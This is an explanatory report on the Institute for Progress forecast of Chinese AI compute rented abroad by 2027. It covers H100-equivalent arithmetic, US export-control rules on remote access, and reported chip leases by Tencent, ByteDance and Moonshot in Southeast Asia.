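# The forecast that China will rent 2.8 million H100-equivalents of AI compute abroad by the end of 2027

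## What does the report forecast, and what do its numbers mean?

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, published a forecast of how much AI compute China would have at the end of 2027. Compute is the processing capacity of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. Part of China's compute is in other countries, where Chinese companies use chips owned by others over the internet, usually by renting them. IFP expected this remote access to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the compute of one Nvidia H100, an American AI chip from 2022. IFP expected China's total compute, at home and abroad, to grow from 4.6 million H100e to 8.8 million over the same year.

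The 2.8 million covers only rented compute, a little under a third of the 8.8 million total, but it is easily mistaken for the total. In the headline of ServerNews' Russian article *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets around US sanctions through the cloud", 2026), China gets the capacity of 2.8 million H100s by 2027, and the 8.8 million figure appears only further down. In spring 2026, a chip count in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* came to about 2.7 million H100e for the entire country, including rented compute, and a demand-side sequel of the same title came to about 2.8 million. The sequel's figure matches IFP's, but IFP's covers only rented compute at the end of 2027.

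Installed compute is counted by the country where the chips are located, and accessible compute by the home country of whoever uses them. If a Beijing company rents a cluster in Malaysia, that cluster is Malaysian installed compute and Chinese accessible compute. IFP's figure of 8.8 million measures accessible compute.

The South China Morning Post reported the forecast in late October, and ServerNews summarized that story. A month later the Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, gave the same totals along with a partial breakdown by source. According to these press accounts, IFP added together Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese users reach through foreign clouds. The accounts give single figures without ranges and don't explain how IFP estimated each part, so readers can't tell whether 2.8 million means close to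 3 million or anywhere from 1 to 5 million. IFP also had a policy case to make, and ServerNews reports that it urged US policymakers to tighten limits on China's use of foreign clouds, on smuggling and on legal chip sales.

According to 정, IFP expected these figures if the trends from before the new US rules continued. The US government then issued a rule in November 2026 that, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, closed the loophole through which Chinese developers rented US compute in overseas data centers. The 2.8 million is best read as the amount of compute China was on course to rent abroad under the earlier trends.

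Chinese companies rent AI compute abroad largely because they cannot freely buy the most advanced US chips. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has required a license to export those chips to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) places this requirement in the context of states' interest in keeping a lead in the most powerful chips. ServerNews reports that since January 2026 the US government has considered applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and comparable chips, on conditions. One condition, which IFP examined in a separate analysis, is that the applicant certify that the sale will not leave US customers with fewer chips. These rules apply to shipping chips, and because using a chip remotely involves no shipment, renting mostly fell outside the controls until November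 2026.

### Chips, training, inference and renting

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. To produce an output, a computer multiplies the input by those numbers, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers. Each multiplication is simple, but there are a huge number of them. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a kind of chip first developed for video games, does many thousands at once. Most AI chips are GPUs or closely related designs. An H100 can carry out nearly 2,000 trillion simple operations a second.

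Training sets a model's parameters. The model predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or a piece of one. Software measures the error and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better, repeating this over trillions of tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would finish in about nine days. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run, and the largest models are bigger than this one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the hardware for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at approximately 25,000 GPUs.

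Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or write software. By the same rule of thumb, it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third as many as training. But inference continues for as long as the model is in use, and the total compute it takes grows with the number of users and how much the model writes for them.

A large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, working in step for weeks, while inference can run on many smaller groups of chips in different buildings. Chinese companies have therefore split the work. People in the data center business told the magazine Caijing, in an article 华尔街见闻 published as *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, that "train abroad, infer at home" had become a common compromise, with heavy training jobs going to data centers in Southeast Asia and lighter inference work staying on chips in China.

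In a rental, a company that is free to buy advanced chips, such as an American cloud provider or a Malaysian data center operator, buys and installs them and pays for the power and cooling. The customer logs in over the internet, uploads its code and training data, and starts the job. When the training run finishes, the customer downloads the model's parameters as a file. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, the file would be 100 to 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The finished model can therefore go to China while the chips stay abroad. Small customers pay by the hour for each chip, and large ones reserve whole clusters, often for years. Before the November rule, according to TechSpot, non-Chinese operators in permitted countries could lawfully buy the chips and resell access to them as a cloud service. A data center executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice"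 for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware while staying within the rules.

### The H100-equivalent

A count of chips on its own says little, because chips differ so much. The A100, the H100's predecessor, does about a third as much arithmetic per second. The B300, a much newer Nvidia chip, does two and a half times as much. Analysts therefore convert everything into one unit, which ChinaTalk adopted to keep its count consistent across chip generations. The conversion is a division:

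H100e = number of chips × (the chip's dense throughput ÷ the H100's dense throughput)

Throughput here means arithmetic operations per second, and "dense" means the chip isn't skipping zeros. Nvidia's chips can skip zeros that fall in a fixed pattern, and the company often advertises the speed with this feature on, which is double the dense speed. Most real work can't use the feature. Dividing a doubled figure for one chip by a dense figure for another gives a ratio twice as large as it should be.

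In 8-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up eight binary digits, an H100 has a dense throughput of about 2,000 trillion operations a second. A B300 in Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks reaches about 5,000 trillion. One B300 is therefore worth about 2.5 H100e, and 100,000 of them are worth about 250,000. (The air-cooled version is a little slower and comes out nearer 2.3.)

The example is close to a real case. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports that the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 GPUs from the American company Oracle in Southeast Asia, and that overseas data centers of this kind have Nvidia's latest chips, such as the B300. The article doesn't say that all 100,000 are B300s. If they are, this one lease would equal a quarter of all the remote access IFP expected at the end of 2026, compared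 with a tenth if they were all H100s. So anyone estimating a national total from news of rental deals has to know or guess which chips each deal covers.

Some analysts count in B300-equivalents (B300e) instead. By the same ratio, IFP's 2.8 million H100e is about 1.1 million B300e. The B300e figure probably describes the hardware better, since few operators would fill a new data center in 2027 with chips from 2022.

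The H100e count also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower and more precise, the ratio between the two chips is again about 2.5. But the B300 can also run 4-bit arithmetic, at about 15,000 trillion operations a second, and the H100 has no 4-bit mode. Comparing the B300's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed makes each B300 worth 7.5 H100e, which triples the H100e count for Tencent's cluster. That comparison is defensible for inference, where developers can often use less precise numbers, but it would be a poor way to compare training capacity.

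The World Bank defines compute as the ability to store, process and transfer data at scale. Even a careful conversion to H100e measures only the processing.

The largest omission from the H100e measure for inference is memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, so it counts as exactly 1 H100e, but it has 141 gigabytes of fast memory where the H100 has 80, and it reads from that memory about 40 percent faster. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. The chip has to read all 70 gigabytes to write one token for one user. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can write at most 48 tokens a second, while an H200 can write about 69. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US limits. IFP estimates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful, which makes an H20 worth roughly a sixth of an H100e. Yet the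 H20's memory is faster than the H100's, and it could write about 57 tokens a second on this task. Operators reduce the effect of memory speed by serving many users at once, since one pass through the memory can then produce a token for each of them, and arithmetic becomes the limit again. Even so, a stock of chips that is small when measured in H100e can have considerable capacity for inference.

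Links between chips matter most for training. When a model trains on 20,000 chips, the calculation is split among them, and they must exchange results at every step. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle. 100,000 chips spread across fifty small sites have the same H100e count as 100,000 in one well-connected hall, but only the hall could train a frontier model in the usual way.

The unit also doesn't account for differences in software. Developers have built their systems around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and China Money Network says this is partly why Nvidia's chips stay popular in China despite the domestic alternatives. A team that moves its work to a Huawei chip may need months of engineering to get near the speed on the data sheet. Nor does the unit account for utilization, the fraction of peak speed that a chip delivers in practice. The nine-day training run above assumed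 40 percent utilization. At 20 percent, it would take nearly eighteen days on the same hardware. A chip that a customer has reserved but left idle still counts in full.

These omissions matter for IFP's forecast because its total of 8.8 million H100e combines very different machines. It would include new Nvidia clusters rented abroad, with fast links and mature software, as well as Chinese chips and smuggled GPUs that may have arrived in small batches. A rented H100e probably provides more training than an average H100e in the rest of the total, so the rented share likely understates how much Chinese developers rely on renting to train their best models. The published figures aren't detailed enough to calculate by how much.

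### The arithmetic of the forecast

The table sets out the reported figures in millions of H100e. The middle row is what remains after subtracting remote access from the total.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Added | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.8-fold |
| Everything else | 3.6 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.7-fold |
| Total | 4.6 | 8.8 | 4.2 | 1.9-fold |

IFP expects rented compute to grow much faster than the rest of China's supply. Renting accounts for 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100e that China adds during 2027, or 43 percent, and its share of the total rises from 22 percent to 32 percent by the end of the year. If Chinese companies kept renting 1 million H100e and the rest of the forecast held, the total would reach 7.0 million, growing by about half instead of nearly doubling.

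The starting figure for remote access is slightly uncertain. 정 reports it as 1 million H100e and as about 24 percent of China's AI compute, but 24 percent of the 4.6 million total is 1.1 million. Starting from 1.1 million, remote access would grow 2.5-fold and supply 40 percent of the added compute, so the discrepancy changes nothing important. Rounding may explain it, or the percentage may belong to a slightly different date, since ServerNews gives 4.6 million as the total "today", in October, while the Korean article gives it as the figure for the end of the year. The Korean article also puts smuggled chips at about 22 percent, and 22 percent of 4.6 million is almost exactly 1 million. The two shares may therefore have been swapped somewhere between the report and the newspapers, though nothing in the coverage confirms it.

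Two other percentages from the same report differ because only one of them counts chips that Chinese companies imported legally. The Korean headline gives 46 percent as the share of China's AI compute that depends on Nvidia chips. That is the sum of the rented 24 percent and the smuggled 22 percent, and it leaves out legal imports. ServerNews includes them and gives about 65 percent as the share of US-designed chips in 2027. 65 percent of the 8.8 million is 5.7 million H100e. If practically all the rented chips are American designs, which seems safe to assume, renting would supply about half of the US-designed compute that China could use at the end of 2027. The other half would already be in Chinese hands, through purchase or smuggling.

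All of these figures are stocks, meaning the compute available on a given day rather than the amount bought or used over a year. A company training a model in the spring of 2027 could not have used clusters that were due to open that December. If remote access had climbed steadily from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e over 2027, the average for the year would have been 1.9 million. That average, more than the year-end figure, would have determined how much training Chinese companies could do abroad that year.

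## How could Chinese companies lawfully rent chips they could not buy?

Renting chips stayed mostly outside US export controls until November 2026 because of how the law defines an export. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, calls this a loophole, as did many US politicians.

The controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover physical goods, software, and technology (know-how such as designs, manuals and technical help). The EAR applies when any of these leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries, or changes hands within one. An Nvidia chip in Malaysia is therefore still subject to US rules, and its owner can't freely sell it to a Chinese company there. But running calculations on the chip for a paying customer is a service, and BIS had held since 2009 that supplying this service is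 not an export.

### The 2009 opinion

BIS (2009) set out that position in a letter answering an inquiry about grid and cloud computing. It concluded that providing computing capacity fell outside the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A provider therefore didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. The provider also would not normally count as the exporter if a foreign customer took data produced on the machines out of the country, since the customer got the main benefit. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that foreign customers use on a US server without downloading it.

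The 2008 inquiry described a service in which customers stored data or ran set programs on a shared pool of machines, and nobody could tell which computer was serving which user. The EAR already contained a limit on remote use. Under a license exception for exporting computers, nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use the exported machines, even over a network. BIS decided that this limit didn't apply to a cloud in which individual systems were impossible to distinguish. A modern AI cluster is quite different, because when a customer reserves 10,000 particular chips for several years, the operator knows exactly which machines the customer is using.

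BIS had also warned that different facts might lead to different obligations, so it had some room to argue that the letter didn't cover large leases of AI chips. But it did not bar such leases when it restricted the chips themselves in 2022. The law firm Wiley Rein writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access to users in places where shipping the same hardware would have required a license.

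### A lease in Malaysia, step by step

Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 10,000 B300s, worth about 25,000 H100e, and leases them to an AI developer in Beijing.

The operator first has to get the chips. Whether the seller needed a US license depended on the destination and on where the buyer was headquartered. BIS added a license requirement for Malaysia as a destination only in November 2026. But according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, sellers already needed a license to send advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in a group of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. The Malaysian operator could therefore buy the 10,000 chips without a license, while a Malaysian subsidiary of the Beijing developer would have needed one.

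This last point caused some confusion. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that the requirement covered overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and that an 18-month enforcement gap may have let some of them buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, without licenses. Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap. The question affected Chinese companies that owned chips abroad, but not those that only leased them.

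Next, the operator and the developer sign a lease. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity on contracts of five to seven years. The operator keeps ownership and physical control of the chips for the whole term. By BIS's reasoning, the lease involves no export or transfer, even though one customer may use the chips for most of their working lives.

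When the developer's engineers connect from Beijing and start a job, most of the traffic flows into the data center, and the operator mainly has to watch what it sends back. It can provide publicly available software, which includes many open-source tools. Under the 2009 opinion, sending the engineers software that the EAR covers, or technical help that isn't public, would be an export and might need a license.

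Finally, the trained model goes to China as a file of parameters, also called weights. BIS's 2009 answer about customers' data suggests that the operator would not be the exporter of this file. BIS included a separate control on weights in its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 but never enforced it. The control covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times the training compute of the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records the control's removal in November 2026.

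Chinese companies could also rent chips located in the United States, where BIS had even less power. BIS could attach conditions when chips were exported to Malaysia, but Tan explains that no export takes place when an American cloud provider buys chips for a data center in Virginia. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably preferred other countries anyway, because US authorities can collect intelligence more easily at home.

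### What was already unlawful

Some rentals were illegal before November 2026. Caijing reported in August 2026 that renting in Southeast Asia was not in itself a violation, but that some related conduct could bring US penalties. The clearest example is moving the chips into China without a license, which is an ordinary export of controlled goods. Another is hiding who the customer is, by concealing the company's real controller or giving the provider false documents, which Caijing describes as conspiracy to evade the controls and making false statements. A customer could not lawfully lie about its nationality even if the provider had no duty to ask.

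Caijing's remaining category is unlicensed renting by companies on US blacklists, where the law is less clear than the magazine suggests. One of the two lists it names, the Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals, is a sanctions list, and sanctions can cover services as well as goods. BIS pointed out in 2009 that a provider might need a Treasury license to serve certain people or countries. The other, BIS's Entity List, restricts sending listed companies items that the EAR covers, and under the 2009 opinion computing capacity is not such an item. It's hard to see why a listed company would have needed a BIS license for a plain rental, unless some other rule or a condition on the chips applied.

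For much of this period, the Entity List also covered fewer companies than BIS wanted. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. After China retaliated with limits on rare-earth exports, the two governments agreed on a truce, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the extension from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026.

Under the 2009 opinion, Americans still needed a license for any service that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowing included being aware of a high probability that the service would do so. This exception was difficult to apply to cloud computing in practice, because the providers described in the inquiry to BIS could not see what their customers were running.

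In the November rule, BIS made what the law firm Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centers that had already given Chinese companies remote access. An operator that relied on the 2009 letter had good grounds to do so, but it might still have to defend a past lease.

### Attempts to close the gap

The Commerce Department first tried to find out who was renting. In January 2024 it proposed requiring US cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify foreign customers' identities. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency powers to counter malicious cyber activity, not on export-control law, and would not have required a license for renting. It also would not have covered the Malaysian operator in the example above,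 because that operator sells its own capacity. The department had not finalized the proposal when the Biden administration ended in January 2025.

In its last days, that administration issued a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, as the rule was formally titled, was published on January 15, 2025. It created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers, and it also contained the control on model weights. The rule would have affected renting mainly by limiting the number of chips abroad. A middle-tier country such as Malaysia could have received roughly 50,000 H100e through the end of 2027 under ordinary licenses, and more through operators that BIS had vetted. IFP's estimate of China's remote access at the end of 2026 is twenty times the ordinary allowance.

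Industry and several US allies objected, and in May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS promised a replacement. The old rule formally remained in place for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster writes that companies were unsure which parts still applied, especially those that restated earlier guidance.

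On the day of the announcement, BIS also published guidance on the use of US chips for AI training. It warned exporters that they might need a license to supply a cloud provider if they knew that the provider would train models for a Chinese company and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance applied the older weapons exceptions to AI, but these still depended on knowledge of a particular harmful use, so it added no restriction on a Chinese company that leased a cluster to train a commercial chatbot.

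BIS could have gone further without new legislation by licensing chips for foreign data centers on condition that the operators not rent them to certain customers. Tan wrote in May 2026 that BIS had not historically used this power, and suggested that officials may not have seen remote access as an urgent threat. BIS had set a related condition for chips inside China, though. Its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on selling chips such as the H200 to China requires the recipient to screen its customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A Malaysian operator whose chips needed no license faced no such condition.

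In Congress, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced the Cloud Security Act on June 26, 2026. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). That might produce useful tips, but a provider that was happy with its Chinese customers could choose not to report them.

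### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would add remote access to the activities that the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers. Tan notes that an earlier version passed the House in 2024 as part of a package of China legislation but stalled in the Senate.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, as the House passed it in January 2026, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. It covers foreign users of any nationality and chips in any country, including the United States. The bill would therefore cover the rentals inside the United States that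 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had little power to stop.

The bill would restrict leases only after BIS wrote regulations specifying which customers, chips and uses needed a license. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the security risk and the likely effect on the US economy, but the committees could not veto the regulations. Once the regulations were in force, both the company that provided the access and the one that used it could face penalties. The definition would cover even negligent access, although the bill leaves in place the stricter standard of intent for criminal cases.

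The *Remote Access Security Act* had nearly unanimous support in the House. Members introduced it on April 7, 2025, and a House committee approved it 51 to 0 two days later, according to FastDemocracy's page on the bill. The full House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's page on the bill. It got 94 percent of the votes cast, under a fast procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority.

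The Senate has been much slower. Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a companion bill on December 17, 2025, which wtfvote.us' page on the *Remote Access Security Act* lists as referred to the Banking Committee. The House bill went to the same committee, and PolicySoup's page on the *Remote Access Security Act* still showed it there in August 2026. If the House bill does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

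### The review of August 2026

By the summer of 2026, the House had voted twice to give BIS power over chip rentals, and the administration had made little use of its existing powers. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that some officials had long wanted to close the gap, but the Commerce Department had shelved its draft rules, including one to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

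The politics changed in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the latest systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around US controls. According to Stanciuc's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Kratsios had not coordinated the statement with the Commerce Department. A few days later BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese AI companies got access to Nvidia hardware overseas.

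The staff set out to list the countries where smugglers were moving restricted chips into China, which is normal work for an enforcement office. They also planned a second list, of countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely, although most of that use was legal. Caijing reported that this was the first time BIS had made cross-border rental a focus of such a review.

The review showed that the administration had started to treat lawful renting as an enforcement problem, although it did not change any rule. Until then, a Chinese company could regard a lease in Malaysia as the safe alternative to smuggling. Now the host country might be put on a list because of such leases, and the law could easily change before a contract of five or more years ended. IFP published its forecast two months later, when its assumption that earlier trends would continue was already in doubt.

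In August it was still unclear whether BIS could regulate cloud contracts at all, since its powers had developed around the movement of goods. The November rule avoided that problem while RASA was still pending, by requiring a license for the chips when the exporter knows they will go to a data center that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The same rule added license requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Thailand. The review's lists could have led to those additions, but the connection is uncertain. In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributes both the decision to issue the rule and its drafting to the National Security Council and the Treasury Department.

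## Which Chinese companies rent chips abroad, where, and from whom?

Tencent and ByteDance have signed most of the publicly known large leases, and most of the chips are in Southeast Asia. Almost everything known about these leases comes from journalists' anonymous sources. Renting was mostly legal until November 2026, but it was politically awkward, and neither the customers nor their providers had much reason to publicize it.

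### Tencent

The largest known deal is Tencent's lease from Oracle. *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the deal who spoke to the Financial Times, Tencent would use about 100,000 advanced AI chips in several Oracle data centers in Southeast Asia for five years. Tencent signed the lease in 2026 for about $7 billion and is paying some 30 percent upfront. Its executives said the compute would first train bigger versions of Hunyuan, the company's family of models, and then run them. Tencent's cloud business might later rent the compute to others.

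Neither company has said which chips the lease covers, according to *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026). The price works out at $70,000 per chip over the five years, or about $1.60 an hour, which Downing puts at 43 percent below the standard rate for renting an H100. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, described below, would cost roughly $69,000 per chip for the hardware alone, and its chips are slightly older than the B300. If Tencent were getting 100,000 B300s, Oracle would barely recover the cost of the machines, before paying for buildings and electricity. Oracle may buy hardware more cheaply than a small operator can, and it will still own the chips when the lease ends, but the price still suggests that many of the chips are older ones such as H100s. The lease would then supply closer to 100,000 H100e than to the 250,000 that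 B300s would provide.

Tencent also rents from neoclouds, smaller operators whose main business is renting out AI chips. One of them, the Japanese company Datasection, announced deals for 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Osaka and Sydney. Datasection described the user only as "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers", according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. The Financial Times' sources identified the customer as Tencent, working through a third party. When asked whether Tencent was the customer, Datasection's chief executive replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet News' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. The contracts are worth more than $1.2 billion and cover a significant portion of the 15,000 chips, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in Wccftech's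 *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*. That is at least $80,000 per chip, well above what Tencent is paying Oracle.

The most recently reported deal is with Nscale, a British neocloud. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), summarizing another Financial Times report, puts Tencent's share at 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. The GB300 combines B300s with a conventional processor, so this probably means 6,000 B300s.

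### ByteDance

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has the largest known cluster after Tencent's. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal's sources said that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian neocloud, to install about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. The B200 is the B300's predecessor and does 8-bit arithmetic at about the same speed, so the cluster would supply about 90,000 H100e. Reuters, relaying the story, said that the cluster would probably cost more than $2.5 billion and that Aolani was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware. ByteDance planned to use the cluster for research outside China and to serve its growing number of AI customers worldwide.

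Aolani would own and run the machines, 500 racks of 72 chips each. It wasn't clear who was paying for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Nvidia had no objection, as long as Aolani followed US export controls in building the cluster. ByteDance was also considering other sites, including one in Indonesia with over 7,000 B200s.

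A much smaller deal in Norway is better documented. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) traces it through the filings of Nscale, which was preparing to sell shares in the United States. Nscale's customer was Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance that provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in its filings for the share sale, and a supporting document listed Spring only as a significant customer, so someone searching the filings for Chinese companies could easily have missed the deal.

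### Alibaba and Moonshot

China Money Network reports that Alibaba is pursuing leases similar to Tencent's but doesn't name a provider or give a number of chips. Alibaba's cloud business also runs its own data centers abroad. In November 2026 it opened its sixth data center in Malaysia and third in the state of Johor, next to Singapore, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии и сделала ставку на импортозамещение* (2026). Alibaba needs a US license to install advanced American chips in these data centers, and ServerNews reports that it is betting on replacing foreign AI chips. A count of rented chips shouldn't include compute that Alibaba owns there.

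Alibaba also supplies compute to Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. Several sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied they were H200s but didn't dispute the arrangement, and it declined to say which chips it had supplied. It isn't clear whether the chips are in China or abroad, because Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented restricted chips from foreign owners overseas and leased the capacity to customers at home.

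The claim about Thailand comes from Michael Kratsios of the White House, who wrote on X in July that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand" (quoted in The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*). Acquiring the servers would have required a US license, but using someone else's in Thailand was generally lawful. Kratsios thought Moonshot had "likely" used the chips to train its models but didn't say that K3 was one of them. According to *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, a Reuters story in The Standard, Moonshot didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, and a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded".

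A person familiar with Moonshot's procurement partly supported the claim, telling Bloomberg that the company could access Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia. Asia Tech Review points out in *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3* that the person didn't specify whether Moonshot was renting or buying the chips.

The Information's sources gave a different account, which Tom's Hardware summarizes in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. They said Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwell chips that two Chinese companies held in their own data centers, and that it had to connect eight-chip servers across several sites because neither company had enough. That doesn't sound like a GB300 cluster, since Nvidia sells the GB300 mainly in racks of 72 chips. The accounts could all be partly true, because a developer runs many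 experiments before the final training run and may use different machines for each. But the only part any company has confirmed is that Alibaba supplied some Nvidia capacity. Nobody has publicly said how many chips Moonshot used in Thailand or who owned them.

Moonshot also had a $150 million deal to rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia, but dropped it after BIS announced the November rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

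### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data center operator based in Singapore, rents Nvidia compute to Chinese customers. US and Singaporean authorities have looked into the company over whether some of its chips were physically moved to China, not over the rentals. Megaspeed denies that any were moved.

*Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Singapore detained Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, during an inquiry into suspected false declarations. It also reports that in 2025 Nvidia's general counsel called the US official in charge of export controls to ask about the American investigation and whether Washington had played any part in the detention. On November 12, 2026, Singapore announced that it had found insufficient evidence against Huang, but it barred her from returning because she had misled the police about her role (Croucher,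 2026).

Two weeks later there were reports that a GB300 rack was at a site in Shanghai linked to Megaspeed. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed how it got to China. One rack is about 180 H100e, too little to affect any national estimate. But if the reports are right, a machine licensed for Malaysia reached Shanghai within about a year.

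Cases like this also make IFP's categories hard to separate. A chip in Malaysia counts as rented if a Chinese company uses it over the internet, but as smuggled if someone moves it to Shanghai. An analyst working from sales records could put the chip in the wrong category or count it in both.

### Why train abroad and run models at home?

Chinese companies send training abroad mainly because they can't get enough high-end chips at home. Experts told Caijing that China has plenty of low-end and mid-range compute but a persistent shortage of the high-end compute needed to train very large models. On average, China's computing facilities had filled only 71 percent of their rack space at the end of June 2026, so companies can be short of compute while data centers are partly empty. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told The Information that training frontier models on domestic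 chips was difficult or impossible. The researcher said the chips were a generation or two behind Nvidia's and that buyers waited several months for them.

If The Information's account is right, K3 also shows why it is hard to train in China on whatever chips are available. Moonshot's engineers would have had to design the run around the slow links between data centers. In a large rented cluster, the provider has already connected the chips.

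Running a finished model is easier to do in China, where companies can use Nvidia's H20, which has fast memory. Moonshot recommends at least 64 H20s to run K3 and reportedly relies on H20s for its own service. Running the model in China also puts it near its Chinese users, so their requests and its answers don't have to cross a border.

This division of labor has exceptions. ByteDance has many users outside China and wants compute close to them, and Tencent plans to run models on the Oracle chips after training them. Moonshot ran short of capacity after K3's release and put new subscribers on a waiting list. It looked for data centers in Europe mainly to run models, though it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. So the rented compute that IFP counts can't all be treated as training capacity.

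### Why Johor?

Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, which has long been Southeast Asia's main data center hub but has little land and tightly limits new data centers. Operators in Johor can use Singapore's international cables and banks and serve its cloud customers while paying less for land and power. Until November 2026, non-Chinese operators in Malaysia could also buy advanced US chips without a license.

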